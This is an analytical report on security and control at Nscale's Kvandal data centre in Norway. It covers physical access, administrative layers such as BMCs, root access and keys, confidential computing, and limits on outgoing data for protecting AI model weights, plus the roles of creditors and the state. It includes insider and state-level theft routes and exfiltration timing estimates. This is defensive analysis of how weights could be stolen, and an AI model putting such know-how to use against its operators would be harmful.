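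Nscale might do the same at Kvandal, or it might leave guarding to Nordscale along with the other building services. Either way, Nordscale's cleaners and maintenance suppliers will need regular access. Operators can escort a contractor who comes once a year, but escorting a cleaner every night is expensive, so they often vet regular workers and give them badges for particular areas. Vetting is harder in Norway than in some countries because an employer can generally demand a police certificate only when a law allows it.

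#### A discarded drive

A failed storage drive needs more care than a failed GPU, because servers often keep a copy of a model on local drives so they can load it quickly after a restart. A drive may also be too damaged to erase but still readable in a specialist laboratory.

The usual procedure is to record a drive's serial number, lock the drive away, and wipe or shred it in front of a witness. Microsoft says in its public Azure documentation that it follows guidelines from the US standards agency NIST for wiping drives, physically destroys those it can't wipe, and keeps a record of the destruction.

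At Kvandal the drives probably belong to Nscale, so Microsoft needs a contractual right to insist on this. Server makers often want failed parts back under warranty, but Dell, for example, sells an option that lets customers keep their drives. Microsoft and Nscale have not published who will hold the drives, where they will go or who will witness their destruction. Encryption would make a lost drive much less dangerous, unless whoever has it also has the key.

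### How a tenant can restrict access

A company that rents part of a data centre can ask for a locked cage around its racks or a hall of its own. It can install its own cameras, post its own guards and require its approval before anyone gets a badge. These measures cost money and slow repairs, so small customers usually rely on the landlord's security. Microsoft has probably reserved most of Kvandal, so it could arrange a dedicated hall or building much more easily than a customer with a few racks.

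Microsoft describes its normal rules in *Azure facilities, premises, and physical security*. Visitors must request access in advance and give a business reason, and Microsoft employees decide whether to approve the request. Permission covers only the areas the visitor needs and expires after a set time. Inside, visitors pass an identity check that includes biometrics, such as a fingerprint. They go through a full-body metal detector when entering and leaving the server area, and may bring in only approved devices. Cameras cover the front and back of every rack. The exit check is particularly relevant to model weights, because a whole model would fit on a few pocket-sized drives.

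Under the same document's rule for sites hosted by another company, the host's staff can't sign in to Azure systems and don't have physical access to Microsoft's rooms and cages. Microsoft presumably wrote this rule for colocation, where the landlord looks after power and cooling outside the cage and Microsoft's staff handle everything inside it.

Kvandal doesn't fit that model. Nscale probably owns the chips and is hiring people to maintain them, so Microsoft can't shut all of Nscale's staff out of the halls unless someone else does the repairs. Microsoft could bring in its own technicians, approve a small group of Nscale employees and watch them on camera, or treat the site as a supplier's facility with different rules. None of the companies has published which arrangement applies. Approving a small group of Nscale employees seems most likely, because Microsoft is paying for working computers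 and would presumably prefer not to repair them itself.

#### How customers check

Nscale accepts physical security requirements from customers. Its job advert for a *Data Center Security Assurance Manager* sought someone to compare each customer's contractual requirements with what is in place at each site, including fences, badges, camera coverage, how long recordings are kept and how escorts work. The manager would give each gap a risk rating and a required repair, and would need evidence before closing it. The job covers all of Nscale's sites, so it should include Kvandal once that site opens.

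Customers can then send their own auditors, which is common in Norway. *Physical Security Director*, a job advertisement from Bulk Infrastructure, another data centre company, asks for experience with audits by large cloud providers and with investigating insiders. Nscale's assurance manager would brief site staff beforehand on what to expect, so auditors are likely to see the site at its best. They might find a broken lock or a missing visitor record, but probably not a technician who copies a drive three months later. Independent certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which Nscale refers to at Glomfjord, are useful evidence that procedures exist and that staff generally follow them, but they can't rule out a determined insider either.

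### Which attackers would this stop?

Guards and locked doors work well against only some attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the one below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources |
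|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

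Ordinary data centre security, such as a fence, a guard and a badge reader, should keep out most intruders at the first two levels. Level 3 is harder because insiders, such as a bribed technician or an angry former employee whose badge still works, already have badges that let them in. The useful defences are to give fewer people access, require two people to be present for sensitive work, search people as they leave and cancel badges on the day someone resigns.

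Kvandal's division of work makes it difficult to vet everyone who enters the halls. Employees of Nscale, Nordscale and Microsoft may all need to enter, as may guards, cleaners and technicians from the rack maker. Each employer hires and vets its own people, so an attacker could exploit a lapse by any one of them. But splitting the work also means that a mechanic doesn't need to know which rack holds which model, and a server engineer doesn't need keys to the electrical rooms.

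At levels 4 and 5, an intelligence agency could recruit a contractor, tamper with a spare part before it reached Norway, or get an agent hired. Local guards are unlikely to notice any of this. Defending against it requires tamper-resistant hardware, strict checks on suppliers, and software that won't release the weights even to someone with physical access to the machine. Since 2025 a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has been working out what the highest level would require of an actual data centre.

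Neither Microsoft nor Nscale has published a RAND security level for Kvandal. Nscale's usual measures, as described in its Glomfjord advertisements, look adequate for level 2 and possibly for the physical part of level 3. This is a rough judgement, because a site's level also depends heavily on its software and networks, and Microsoft may have required much more at Kvandal than Nscale provides at Glomfjord.

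### Who can cancel a badge?

The company that decides who may enter the halls has more control than one that only has staff inside. It can admit or refuse technicians and contractors, and remove another company's staff after a dispute. At Glomfjord, an Nscale manager oversees access. If Nscale has the same arrangement at Kvandal, it can exclude Nordscale's staff and, in practice, Microsoft's too, although excluding Microsoft's might breach the contract.

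Nordkraft's position would be stronger if Nordscale ran the guards and the badge system. Nscale could still use its majority to replace Nordscale's directors, but this takes time, and guards normally follow the instructions of the company that manages them. Microsoft would have the strongest position if it had a dedicated hall with its own locks and guards. Even then, Nscale would own the building around it, and Nordscale's staff would probably run the cooling pumps.

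Norway's Electronic Communications Act defines a data centre as a facility, or part of one, used to house, connect and run computing and network equipment, according to *Datasenternæringen i Norge*, by the Norwegian research foundation Fafo. The act requires data centre operators to register with the communications authority, Nkom, and to keep their sites properly secured. The registration for Kvandal should show whether Nscale or Nordscale has accepted those duties.

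## Who would have administrative control over the model weights?

Microsoft would probably have administrative control over any model weights at Kvandal. It appears to be renting bare-metal servers, on which the customer installs its own operating system and holds the passwords. Nscale would still control the layers underneath, including the firmware and the system that tests and repairs the machines, so it could switch a model off. Neither company has announced how Microsoft encrypts the weights or who holds the keys, which would determine whether Nscale could also read them.

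According to Rijo, Nscale's prospectus contains the terms of its largest customer contracts. Those terms may partly show who would have administrative control over the model weights, but press accounts of the prospectus focus on prices, deadlines and penalties.

### What could each administrator do?

A rented AI cluster runs several layers of software, from the firmware on the circuit boards to the program that answers users' questions. Each layer can have its own administrators. Someone who controls a lower layer can generally interfere with everything above it, unless encryption stops them.

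The clearest public account of what Nscale lets customers control is Computacenter's *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud*, a reseller's entry in a British government catalogue. Customers manage the service through a website, a command line or their own programs. They can't change the firmware, the network hardware's configuration, the storage system's internals or the basic cloud software, which remain "operator-controlled by Nscale". The entry is for British public bodies, so it is evidence of Nscale's standard practice, not of what Microsoft negotiated.

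#### Firmware and management controllers

A server normally contains a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own network connection and works even when the server is off. An administrator can use it to restart the server, update its firmware or start it from a different disk, without entering the building.

Whoever controls the BMC can therefore stop a model at any time. They could also start the server with their own operating system and copy any unencrypted files on its drives. Malicious firmware might also read a running server's memory, though such firmware takes much more skill to write. Outsiders attack these controllers too. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in widely used BMC software to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

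Nscale sets up this layer with its own software, Fleet Operations. According to Nscale's *The lifecycle of a node* (2025), the software checks each server's firmware, configures the BMC and the network, and runs stress tests before a customer gets the machine. After the customer has finished with it, Fleet Operations checks it again and installs any missing updates. Nscale requires human approval for each new automated step at first, then gradually removes that requirement as its confidence grows. Automation saves a lot of work, but an intruder who took over Fleet Operations might be able to alter thousands of servers at once.

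The software also works on machines that customers are using. In *The GPU fleet that fixes itself*, Ahner (2026) wrote that diagnosis begins within seconds of a fault and includes tests of memory, networking and storage. Customers never see the system. Ahner did not explain how it tests a server that runs the customer's own operating system. If it restarts the server with Nscale's software, the memory is cleared, but the system may be able to access files on the local drives. If it relies on a small program inside the customer's operating system, that program runs alongside the model, and Microsoft would want to inspect it.

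#### Network and storage

Weights cross the network whenever a server loads them from central storage, and parts of the computation cross it if a model runs on several racks. A network administrator could copy unencrypted traffic or disconnect a server. Dell supplies and supports network switches for Nscale, so its technicians may also occasionally need access to the network.

Storage administrators manage the file systems that hold the weights when no server is using them. They could copy the files, delete them or replace them with a tampered version. If the customer has encrypted the files with a key the administrators don't have, a copy is useless to them, but they can still delete the originals.

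Each backup of a frontier model would be another complete copy, possibly in another building with different staff. Computacenter lists trained models and their weights among the data that Nscale's service can back up, and describes a setup with several data centres for disaster recovery. Customers choose what to back up.

#### Operating system and virtualisation

Root is the operating system account with unrestricted access. On an ordinary bare-metal server, anyone with root can read the weights in memory, copy them, change them or stop the model.

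Virtual machines share a server and are controlled by a program called a hypervisor. Whoever administers the hypervisor can also normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. On the shared service that Computacenter resells, the supplier provides the hypervisor. A bare-metal customer can install its own or do without one.

A provider can hand over a bare-metal server without knowing any of the customer's passwords. In *Bare metal*, Denvr Dataworks, which also rents out GPUs, asks the customer for an operating system image, a disk layout and a public key for remote login. Only the customer has the matching private key. Nscale describes its own version in similar terms in *Infrastructure Services*, promising "full control of the compute layer", including the GPU drivers.

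#### Scheduler, serving software and keys

The scheduler assigns jobs to servers. Its administrator can stop any job and can usually start a new one with the same permissions as the model, which is enough to copy the weights. Nscale offers managed versions of Kubernetes and Slurm, the two common schedulers for AI, according to its *Platform Services*.

The customer's serving software loads the weights and turns users' requests into answers. The software's administrators can normally read and replace the weights, because the software needs a working copy. They can also change how the model behaves without changing the weights, for example by editing its standing instructions or removing a safety filter. Ordinary users only exchange text with the model.

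Anyone with both the encryption key and a copy of the encrypted weights can unlock the model on any suitable machine, but neither is enough alone. A key holder can also refuse to release the key, and the servers then can't load the model again after a restart.

### Three ways to divide access

The table shows the usual division of work under Microsoft's probable arrangement, the one OpenAI first discussed, and a cluster that Nscale runs as a managed service. It is based on the assumption that OpenAI, too, would have rented bare metal. It leaves out confidential computing, which can remove some of these powers.

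| | Microsoft rents bare metal and runs models in Azure | OpenAI rents bare metal directly | Nscale runs a managed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and BMCs | Nscale, perhaps under Microsoft's rules | Nscale, perhaps under OpenAI's rules | Nscale |
| Network and central storage | Nscale, Microsoft or both | Mostly Nscale | Nscale |
| Root access to servers | Microsoft | OpenAI | Nscale |
| Scheduler | Microsoft | OpenAI | Nscale |
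| Serving software | Microsoft, or OpenAI as its customer | OpenAI | The customer |
| Encryption keys | Microsoft, or OpenAI through Azure | OpenAI | Nscale, or the customer if it asks |
| Logs | Microsoft for servers and models, Nscale for hardware | OpenAI for servers and models, Nscale for hardware | Nscale, with access for the customer |
| Could read the weights with its normal access | Microsoft, and OpenAI if it loaded them | OpenAI | The customer and Nscale |

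Administrators who misuse their access are hard to catch if they can delete the logs of what they did. Nscale says its staff's access to customers' systems follows an approval process with full logging, and that it publishes audit trails. Customers of the service Computacenter resells can see the supplier's activity in real time, and the records are kept for at least 12 months. These are good terms, but customers still rely on the supplier's systems to record what its staff do. A copy of the logs sent straight to the customer's own servers is harder to falsify.

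#### Which arrangement fits Narvik?

The public evidence best fits Microsoft renting bare-metal servers from Nscale for Azure. Microsoft is the customer and intends to serve its own customers from the site. Nscale (2025) wrote that the GPUs in Microsoft's similar order for Loughton would "power Microsoft Azure services". Microsoft already has its own operating systems, hypervisor and scheduler for Azure, so it has little reason to pay Nscale for another set. Microsoft also bars the staff of outside hosts from signing in to Azure systems, according to its documentation.

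Nscale's product range fits this too. Nscale's *GPU Clusters* offers dedicated clusters with Kubernetes, with Slurm or as bare metal. SiliconANGLE described the bare-metal version as meant for customers with more advanced requirements, which would include Microsoft.

Some of the wording seems to favour a managed service, but it is also consistent with bare metal. Nscale called Narvik "solely managed by Nscale" when explaining the end of the joint venture with Aker, not when describing who has administrative access. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale gave Glomfjord as an example of a data centre built only for GPU-as-a-service, a term that covers both bare metal and managed clusters. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's deal with IREN is a "GPU cloud services contract", which could also mean either.

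Satellite images and chip orders can't show who would have administrative control over the model weights, because the equipment may be identical whoever has it. *On-Prem Cloud Platform*, from the French cloud company OVHcloud, describes a product with the same hardware and network separation in its self-managed and fully managed versions. But in the self-managed version, the customer's staff can log in to the machines that control the whole platform.

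Microsoft may also have negotiated more control than a bare-metal contract usually gives a customer. It could require its approval for every firmware update, or run the BMC network itself. Microsoft is renting tens of thousands of GPUs, so Nscale would have good reason to agree.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files on a drive. Nscale encrypts customers' data and keeps separate keys for each customer. For customers with stricter needs, it offers to connect to outside key-management systems. If Nscale manages the keys, encryption protects against someone who finds a discarded drive, but perhaps not against an Nscale administrator. If Microsoft keeps the keys in its own system, neither could read a stolen file unless they also got the key from a running server.

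Encryption in transit protects data as it moves across a network. According to Microsoft's Azure documentation, network equipment automatically encrypts traffic between its data centres. Microsoft could use the same method on a link to Narvik. Computacenter lists standard encryption methods for Nscale's service, such as TLS, which also protects ordinary websites, but states that the service is not secure against future quantum computers. A spy could record encrypted weights today and perhaps decrypt them years later, although the model would be worth much less by then.

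The weights are harder to encrypt while the model is running, because a chip has to work on the actual numbers. Without further protection, they are readable in memory, even if they are encrypted on drives and cables. With confidential computing, the processor creates a virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor and the server's administrators can't read. The GPU accepts work only from that virtual machine, and the two encrypt the data they send each other.

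#### How a server gets the key

The customer also needs to know that the protection is on before it sends the key. Attestation provides this evidence. Microsoft's name for the whole process on Azure is secure key release, and it works roughly like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and stores the key in a key service outside the data centre. It also writes a release policy, which specifies the hardware and software that may receive the key.
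2. A server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor and the GPUs each produce a signed report. It contains the fingerprints, the firmware versions and whether the protection is on. It also contains a random number from the party checking it, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
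4. A verification service checks the signatures against certificates from the chips' makers. If the reports are genuine, it issues a signed token.
5. The key service compares the token with the release policy. If they match, it encrypts the key so that only that virtual machine can open it, and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPUs.

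If Nscale installed an altered version of any firmware that the reports cover, the fingerprint would not match and the key service would not release the key. A technician who moved an encrypted drive to another machine would also be unable to decrypt it.

The owner still has to trust the chipmakers, the verification service and whoever can edit the release policy. An administrator who can add software images to the policy could approve one that copies the weights. If OpenAI used Azure's key service, it would want to prevent Microsoft from making that change alone.

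Under the bare-metal arrangement, the hypervisor at Kvandal belongs to Microsoft, so a virtual machine protected by confidential computing would shield OpenAI's weights from Microsoft's server administrators as well as from Nscale's. It would add little protection if Microsoft ran the model itself under its licence, because Microsoft would then control the software inside the virtual machine.

#### What it costs and where it stops

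The protection slows a model only slightly when it is answering users. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared the same jobs with the protection on and off.

| Job | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The calculations run at almost full speed. Most of the loss comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange, and they exchange far more in training. The figures are for well-configured systems, so a poorly configured one could lose more speed.

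On Microsoft's order of 30,000 Rubin GPUs, a 3% loss would be like giving up 900 GPUs, and a 13% loss like giving up 3,900. Microsoft could well accept the smaller loss to protect a frontier model. The estimate is rough because the benchmark used at most eight previous-generation GPUs, while a Rubin rack connects 72.

In January 2026 Nvidia presented its Vera Rubin rack as the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, including the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them. This implies that the GB300 racks in Microsoft's first order don't have the same protection. If so, Microsoft has a security reason to put its most valuable models on the Rubin machines it has also ordered.

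Even with confidential computing, the host can switch off the server and stop the model from running. Confidential computing also does not protect the weights if the serving software has a flaw that lets an attacker extract them. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can weaken the protection. Intel and AMD, which make many of the processors that support confidential computing, replied that the features are not designed to stop physical attacks. Nvidia said that physical security at the site reduces the risk.

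Those replies are reasonable for most customers, but they matter at Kvandal because Nscale's staff will probably handle the machines routinely. Microsoft therefore can't rely on encryption alone and still needs cameras, escorts and checks on repairs.

### What do the AI companies say they use?

In June 2024, OpenAI explained how it protected the weights of its research models, which were then on Azure. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held the weights, and servers could send data only to a list of approved internet addresses. In May 2024, OpenAI had also called for the industry to develop GPUs that could prove their identity, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reached an authorised chip.

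Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The next month it published a paper with the security company Pattern Labs on how confidential computing could protect both weights and users' data, but described this as research, not a finished system. Anthropic rents from Nscale in the United States, so it faces much the same problem with that supplier as Microsoft does.

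Microsoft has sold virtual machines with confidential H100 GPUs since 2024. In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, it promises stronger security for more dangerous models. In 2024 it also offered a preview of OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper that used confidential computing to keep users' recordings inside protected virtual machines. OpenAI had already published Whisper's weights, so the test was about protecting the recordings rather than the weights.

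None of this shows what Microsoft will use at Kvandal. The most widely shared measures are ordinary, such as requiring two people's approval and limiting outbound data. They work on any generation of chip, but only if the company that wants the protection controls the equipment that enforces it.

### How quickly could a model leave?

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB, or 8 × 10¹² bits. On a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data centre, a complete copy would take

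8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the servers holding the weights could send out only 10 GB a day, the same copy would take

1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days.

A guard or a monitoring team is unlikely to stop a theft that takes 13 minutes. If the theft takes 100 days, somebody has a fair chance of noticing the traffic, and the developer may have released a better model before it finishes.

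The limit has to cover all the affected servers together. If each server had its own allowance of 10 GB a day, a thief who controlled ten of them could finish copying the weights in ten days. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 would cut that to five days.

A low limit on outgoing data would be hard to apply to the whole site because normal traffic is so large. Suppose a rack writes 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. It would send out about 35 GB of text a day, and the 417 racks in the Rubin order would send out more than 14 TB, equal to 14 copies of the model. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would hardly slow a thief. The operator therefore needs a strict limit on the systems that store or load weights, and a separate, closely monitored route for answers to users.

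Nscale says it can build sites with no outside connection. Such a site would suit a government that trains a secret model there, but not a data centre that has to serve Azure customers across Europe.

#### Who sets the limit?

The limit protects only against people who can't change or remove it. A limit in the server's operating system doesn't stop someone with root access. A limit on Nscale's routers can stop a rogue Microsoft engineer, but may not stop the Nscale employee who manages those routers. If Microsoft's own equipment enforces the limit, it can stop a rogue Nscale employee, but may not stop the Microsoft engineer who manages that equipment.

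Nscale could limit the traffic leaving the building, and Microsoft could limit the traffic entering the rest of its network from Narvik. A thief inside Microsoft would face both limits only if all traffic had to pass through both. The separate network for the BMCs needs its own limit, because Nscale's staff presumably reach it from outside the site.

Limits on how much data can be sent out don't protect encryption keys, because a typical key is only 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and would fit in a text message. A thief who had already taken an encrypted drive out of the building would need to send out only the key. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying out a drive with unencrypted weights, so searches at the exit still matter.

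### Reading the weights and stopping the model

The power to read weights and the power to stop a model from running often belong to different people.

| Who | Read the weights at Kvandal | Stop their use there |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Probably, unless OpenAI uses confidential computing against it | Yes |
| OpenAI, as an Azure customer | Yes, for models it loads itself | Yes, for those models |
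| Nscale | Not with its normal access, if Microsoft has root and the keys | Yes |
| Operators of the power supply | No | Yes, by cutting power |
| Nvidia | Only through a malicious update that someone else installs | Not directly |

The power to read the weights is more serious than the power to shut down the machines, because once someone copies the weights, the developer can't take the knowledge back or reliably find every copy. If Kvandal shut down, Microsoft would lose computing capacity until the machines restarted, but it could run the same model in another data centre in the meantime.

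Contracts deal with outages much better than with theft, because a stolen frontier model might be worth more than any compensation Nscale could pay. Computacenter lists an availability target of at least 99.9%, which allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, and discounts if the service falls short. Under its deal with Nebius, another neocloud, Microsoft can claim credits or end parts of the contract if Nebius delivers late or has too many outages, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026).

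Key holders can also stop a model, but often not at once. If OpenAI withdrew a key, servers that had already loaded the weights would keep running until they restarted or the software had to retrieve the key again. Nscale could stop the same servers within minutes by turning them off, but it could not start the model again without the key.

#### Does the tenant alone control the weights?

This is mostly true of day-to-day access, as long as a bare-metal tenant also keeps the encryption keys.

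Nscale also has some control over the machines, because it prepares their firmware and diagnoses faults. Microsoft can detect many unwanted changes through attestation, but only if the hardware supports it and Microsoft checks the reports. On servers without confidential computing, Microsoft is trusting Nscale not to misuse lower layers such as the firmware.

OpenAI is not the tenant either, even if the weights are its own. At this site it would at most be Microsoft's customer. If Microsoft ran an OpenAI model under its own licence, OpenAI might have no login to the servers. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service with OpenAI's models states that Microsoft operates the service and that the service does not interact with OpenAI's own services.

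#### Does the host control them because it has the machines?

Nscale could switch off the servers, disconnect them or refuse to repair them, and in the short term Microsoft could do little except use another site. Nscale's staff also have more opportunities than outsiders to attack the machines, because Nscale has possession of them. But if the weights are encrypted, the staff could read them only by getting the key, defeating the protection of a running server, or finding a copy that Microsoft had left unencrypted.

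The claim would be much stronger for a managed cluster, because a few of Nscale's administrators could probably copy the weights with their normal access. Whether Nscale provides bare metal or a managed service therefore matters more than who owns the building.

A responsibility table attached to the contract would probably show how Microsoft and Nscale have divided these tasks. Such tables list who does each task, who answers for it, and who must be consulted or informed. Computacenter says that Nscale uses this method to agree its more advanced support. The most useful lines for Narvik would cover BMC passwords, firmware approval, encryption keys and outbound limits.

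## Could creditors, new owners or governments override these roles?

Creditors or a new owner could take over Nscale's role at Kvandal, and the Norwegian government could probably stop the site from operating. If Microsoft holds the encryption keys, as seems likely, whoever took over the site would get the buildings and perhaps the chips, but only encrypted copies of the model weights. A government that wanted to read the weights would have to go to Microsoft or OpenAI, and the US government is best placed to do that.

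### If Nscale couldn't repay its loans

Nscale depends on raising more money. It expects to report a net loss of $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, according to Dina, and its campus for Anthropic needs at least another $30 billion. In July it closed a $900 million revolving credit facility to fund its expansion on three continents, Telecompaper reported.

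Financial trouble at the parent company need not spread to Narvik, because repayment of the $790 million loan for the halls depends mainly on the project's own income. But many loan agreements contain a cross-default clause, which makes a default on one loan count as a default on another. Nobody has published the Narvik agreement, so it isn't clear whether it has one.

A borrower can also default without missing a payment, for example by finishing construction too late or losing its main customer. Lenders usually renegotiate first, because a half-built data centre is hard to sell. If that fails, they can normally take these steps:

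1. They stop paying out the loan and demand immediate repayment of what the borrower has already drawn.
2. They take control of the project's bank accounts, including the one that receives the customer's payments.
3. They use their pledge over the project company's shares to take the company or sell it. The new owner can then replace the directors, and the new directors can look for another operator.
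4. They ask a court to order a sale of the land and buildings.

Lenders generally prefer the third step to the fourth, because the company keeps its contracts, licences and staff when its shares change hands. At Kvandal, a new owner could replace Nordscale if Nordscale's contract allowed it.

The lenders behind the $1.4 billion GPU loan could try to seize the chips it paid for. If some of those chips are at Kvandal, the GPU lenders might need the hall lenders' cooperation to remove them. Creditors in this position often agree in advance how long the equipment may stay and who pays for its electricity. The GPU lenders would probably rather leave the racks running for Microsoft than sell them second-hand. Norway's public register of charges over movable property should show a charge over the chips if a Norwegian company owns them.

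#### How a customer protects itself

A large customer usually signs a direct agreement with the lenders and the project company. The customer promises to warn the lenders before it cancels its contract, and to give them time to fix the problem or bring in another operator. In return, the lenders promise not to interfere with the customer as long as it keeps paying.

Microsoft would particularly need the lenders' promise because it appears to be buying a service rather than leasing a hall. A tenant can register a lease in the Norwegian land register to protect it against later buyers and creditors, but a buyer of computing capacity normally has nothing to register. If the Norwegian company went bankrupt, the bankruptcy estate could choose whether to continue the contract. If it declined, Microsoft could claim damages but might recover little.

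A careful customer would also ask for the right to approve a replacement operator and to wipe the machines before anyone moves them. Microsoft's payments are so important to the Narvik loan that a direct agreement very probably exists, but neither side has published one.

#### Eksfin's part

Nscale and Latham & Watkins both list Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency, as a "mandated lead arranger", one of the institutions that put the financing together. Neither states Eksfin's share or says whether it is lending money or guaranteeing the banks' loans.

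As a lender through Eksfin, the Norwegian state would have a vote on whether to waive a breach or enforce the security. If the five institutions lent equal amounts, Eksfin's share would be $158 million, or 20%. European loan agreements commonly require the approval of lenders holding two-thirds of the loan for such decisions, so with 20% Eksfin could neither decide alone nor block the others. Lending would not give it a regulator's powers.

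### If the site changed owner or lost Microsoft

Nscale's planned New York listing would change who owns the English parent, but not which companies own the halls and chips. A lobbying registration filed in July with the Clerk of the House of Representatives (2026) lists Aker DC Holdings AS as owning 22.68% of a client that appears to be Nscale. After a listing, anyone who bought a majority of the voting shares could choose the parent's directors and, through them, who manages Kvandal.

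Anyone buying the site alone would probably buy the company that owns it. If the buyer took only the land and machines, the parties would have to transfer the customer contract and the electricity licence separately, which is also why lenders prefer to take shares. Large customers often negotiate a right to leave if a competitor or a sanctioned company takes control of the supplier. It is not known whether Microsoft has this right at Narvik.

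Microsoft could also be the one to go. It left Loughton, where it would have been the anchor tenant according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*, before the site was running, so it presumably had no data there to remove. Leaving Kvandal after it opened would take more work:

- Microsoft would copy anything it wanted to keep and move its services to other data centres.
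- It would delete the encryption keys, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups it has forgotten about. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key.
- Someone would wipe or destroy every drive, not just the failed ones.
- Both companies would cancel logins and badges. Nscale would change the passwords of the management controllers and reinstall the firmware, in case the old tenant had left something behind.

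The Norwegian data centre regulation requires operators to have procedures for deletion and access control, but the contract has to specify who carries out each step. In a sudden exit, for example after a bankruptcy, Microsoft's staff might not be able to get into the halls. They could still delete the encryption keys from another country, which is a strong reason to store those keys outside Kvandal.

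Microsoft's departure could lead to a default. The lenders would then want a new customer quickly, and the security terms could be renegotiated.

### What could Norway order?

#### The data centre rules

Norway has regulated data centre security since January 2025, when the new Electronic Communications Act took effect. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 1 (2024–2025)* (2024), the text as parliament passed it, lists adequate security in data centres as one of the Act's purposes. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), a regulation from the digitalisation ministry, sets out the detailed duties for operators of data centres above 0.5 MW.

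An operator must register with Nkom before it starts operating. It must assess its risks, make sure its contractors follow the security rules, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Nkom can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense and fine a company up to 5% of its turnover. The Act also allows operators to require a police certificate from certain staff, according to a presentation on the website of Datacenter Forum, an industry events company.

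The government tightened the rules on 1 July 2026, according to CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026). Operators must keep an up-to-date list of their customers and the location of each customer's equipment. Under certain conditions, they must disclose information about named customers to Nkom, the National Security Authority (NSM), the Police Security Service (PST) and the police. At Kvandal, the list would presumably name Microsoft but not Microsoft's own customers. During the consultation, the trade association Norsk Datasenterindustri had complained that the proposal did not clearly define "customer".

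None of these duties requires an operator to hand over the data on a customer's servers. The government has indicated that later legislation may extend some of the duties to companies that store or host data, according to BAHR's *New Electronic Communications Act*. The law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig notes in *The Digital Security Act and the Digital Security Regulations* that a separate act already covers cloud services, but it too concerns protecting systems and reporting incidents.

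There is no public record of Nscale, Nordscale or the Kvandal site registering with Nkom. The duty to register applies only from the start of operations, so this isn't evidence of a breach. Since July, registrations have also had to name the building's owner, so Kvandal's should show which company owns the halls.

Supervision has been fairly light so far. Nkom's *Tilsynsrapport, IKT-sikkerhet i datasenter* (2026) covers 17 operators, who assessed their own digital security and scored an average of 7.7 out of 10. They had the most to improve in security monitoring and in the security of servers and other computers. Nkom wanted an overview, so the exercise can't show how well any particular site would resist an attack.

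#### Could the state take the site's electricity?

Norway's government can now take away grid capacity that a data centre has reserved but not yet used. A new section of the Energy Act, also in force since 1 July 2026, lets the government order grid companies to connect a particular customer first for reasons of national security, even if others lose their reservations. According to CMS, customers keep any capacity they have already started using, but investing in a site is not enough to protect a reservation.

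Kvandal is exposed to this because almost all of its 230 MW reservation appears to be unused. Even after the first hall opens, the government could reassign the part meant for later halls. It has not set up a compensation scheme, but it intends to use this authority only in rare cases, so the risk is probably small. Nscale's lenders still have a reason to want the halls connected soon.

#### The Security Act

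The Security Act has much stronger rules, but most of them apply to a private company only if a ministry or NSM designates it. To be designated, the company must handle classified information, or control systems or carry out activities vital to a "fundamental national function", according to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *Act relating to national security (Security Act)* (2018). Parliament amended the designation rule in 2023, but the ministry's English translation does not yet include the change.

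The Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway* says that some data centres are already under the Act and that the government plans to assess more, but it does not name them. The Act requires the authorities to notify the company but not the public, so Kvandal could be under it without an announcement. Designation seems unlikely while the site is unfinished, but would become more likely if Norwegian hospitals, banks or public bodies came to depend on services running there.

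Inspectors can demand access to a designated company's premises and computer systems, and order security improvements if the cost is reasonable. A ministry can also require security vetting for people who enter a critical site. If Norway designated Nscale but not Microsoft, inspectors could examine Nscale's doors, network and firmware systems, but they would not necessarily get Microsoft's keys.

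Anyone who acquires at least a third of a designated company, or otherwise gains significant influence over it, must notify the authorities. *Doing Business In* (Sætermo, 2026) still gives one-third as the current threshold, but an amendment that Stortinget passed in 2023 would lower it to 10%. In April, the law firm Wikborg Rein wrote in *Defence investments and ownership control* (2026) that the amendment was not yet in force and would also require buyers to notify again at 20%, one-third, 50%, two-thirds and 90%.

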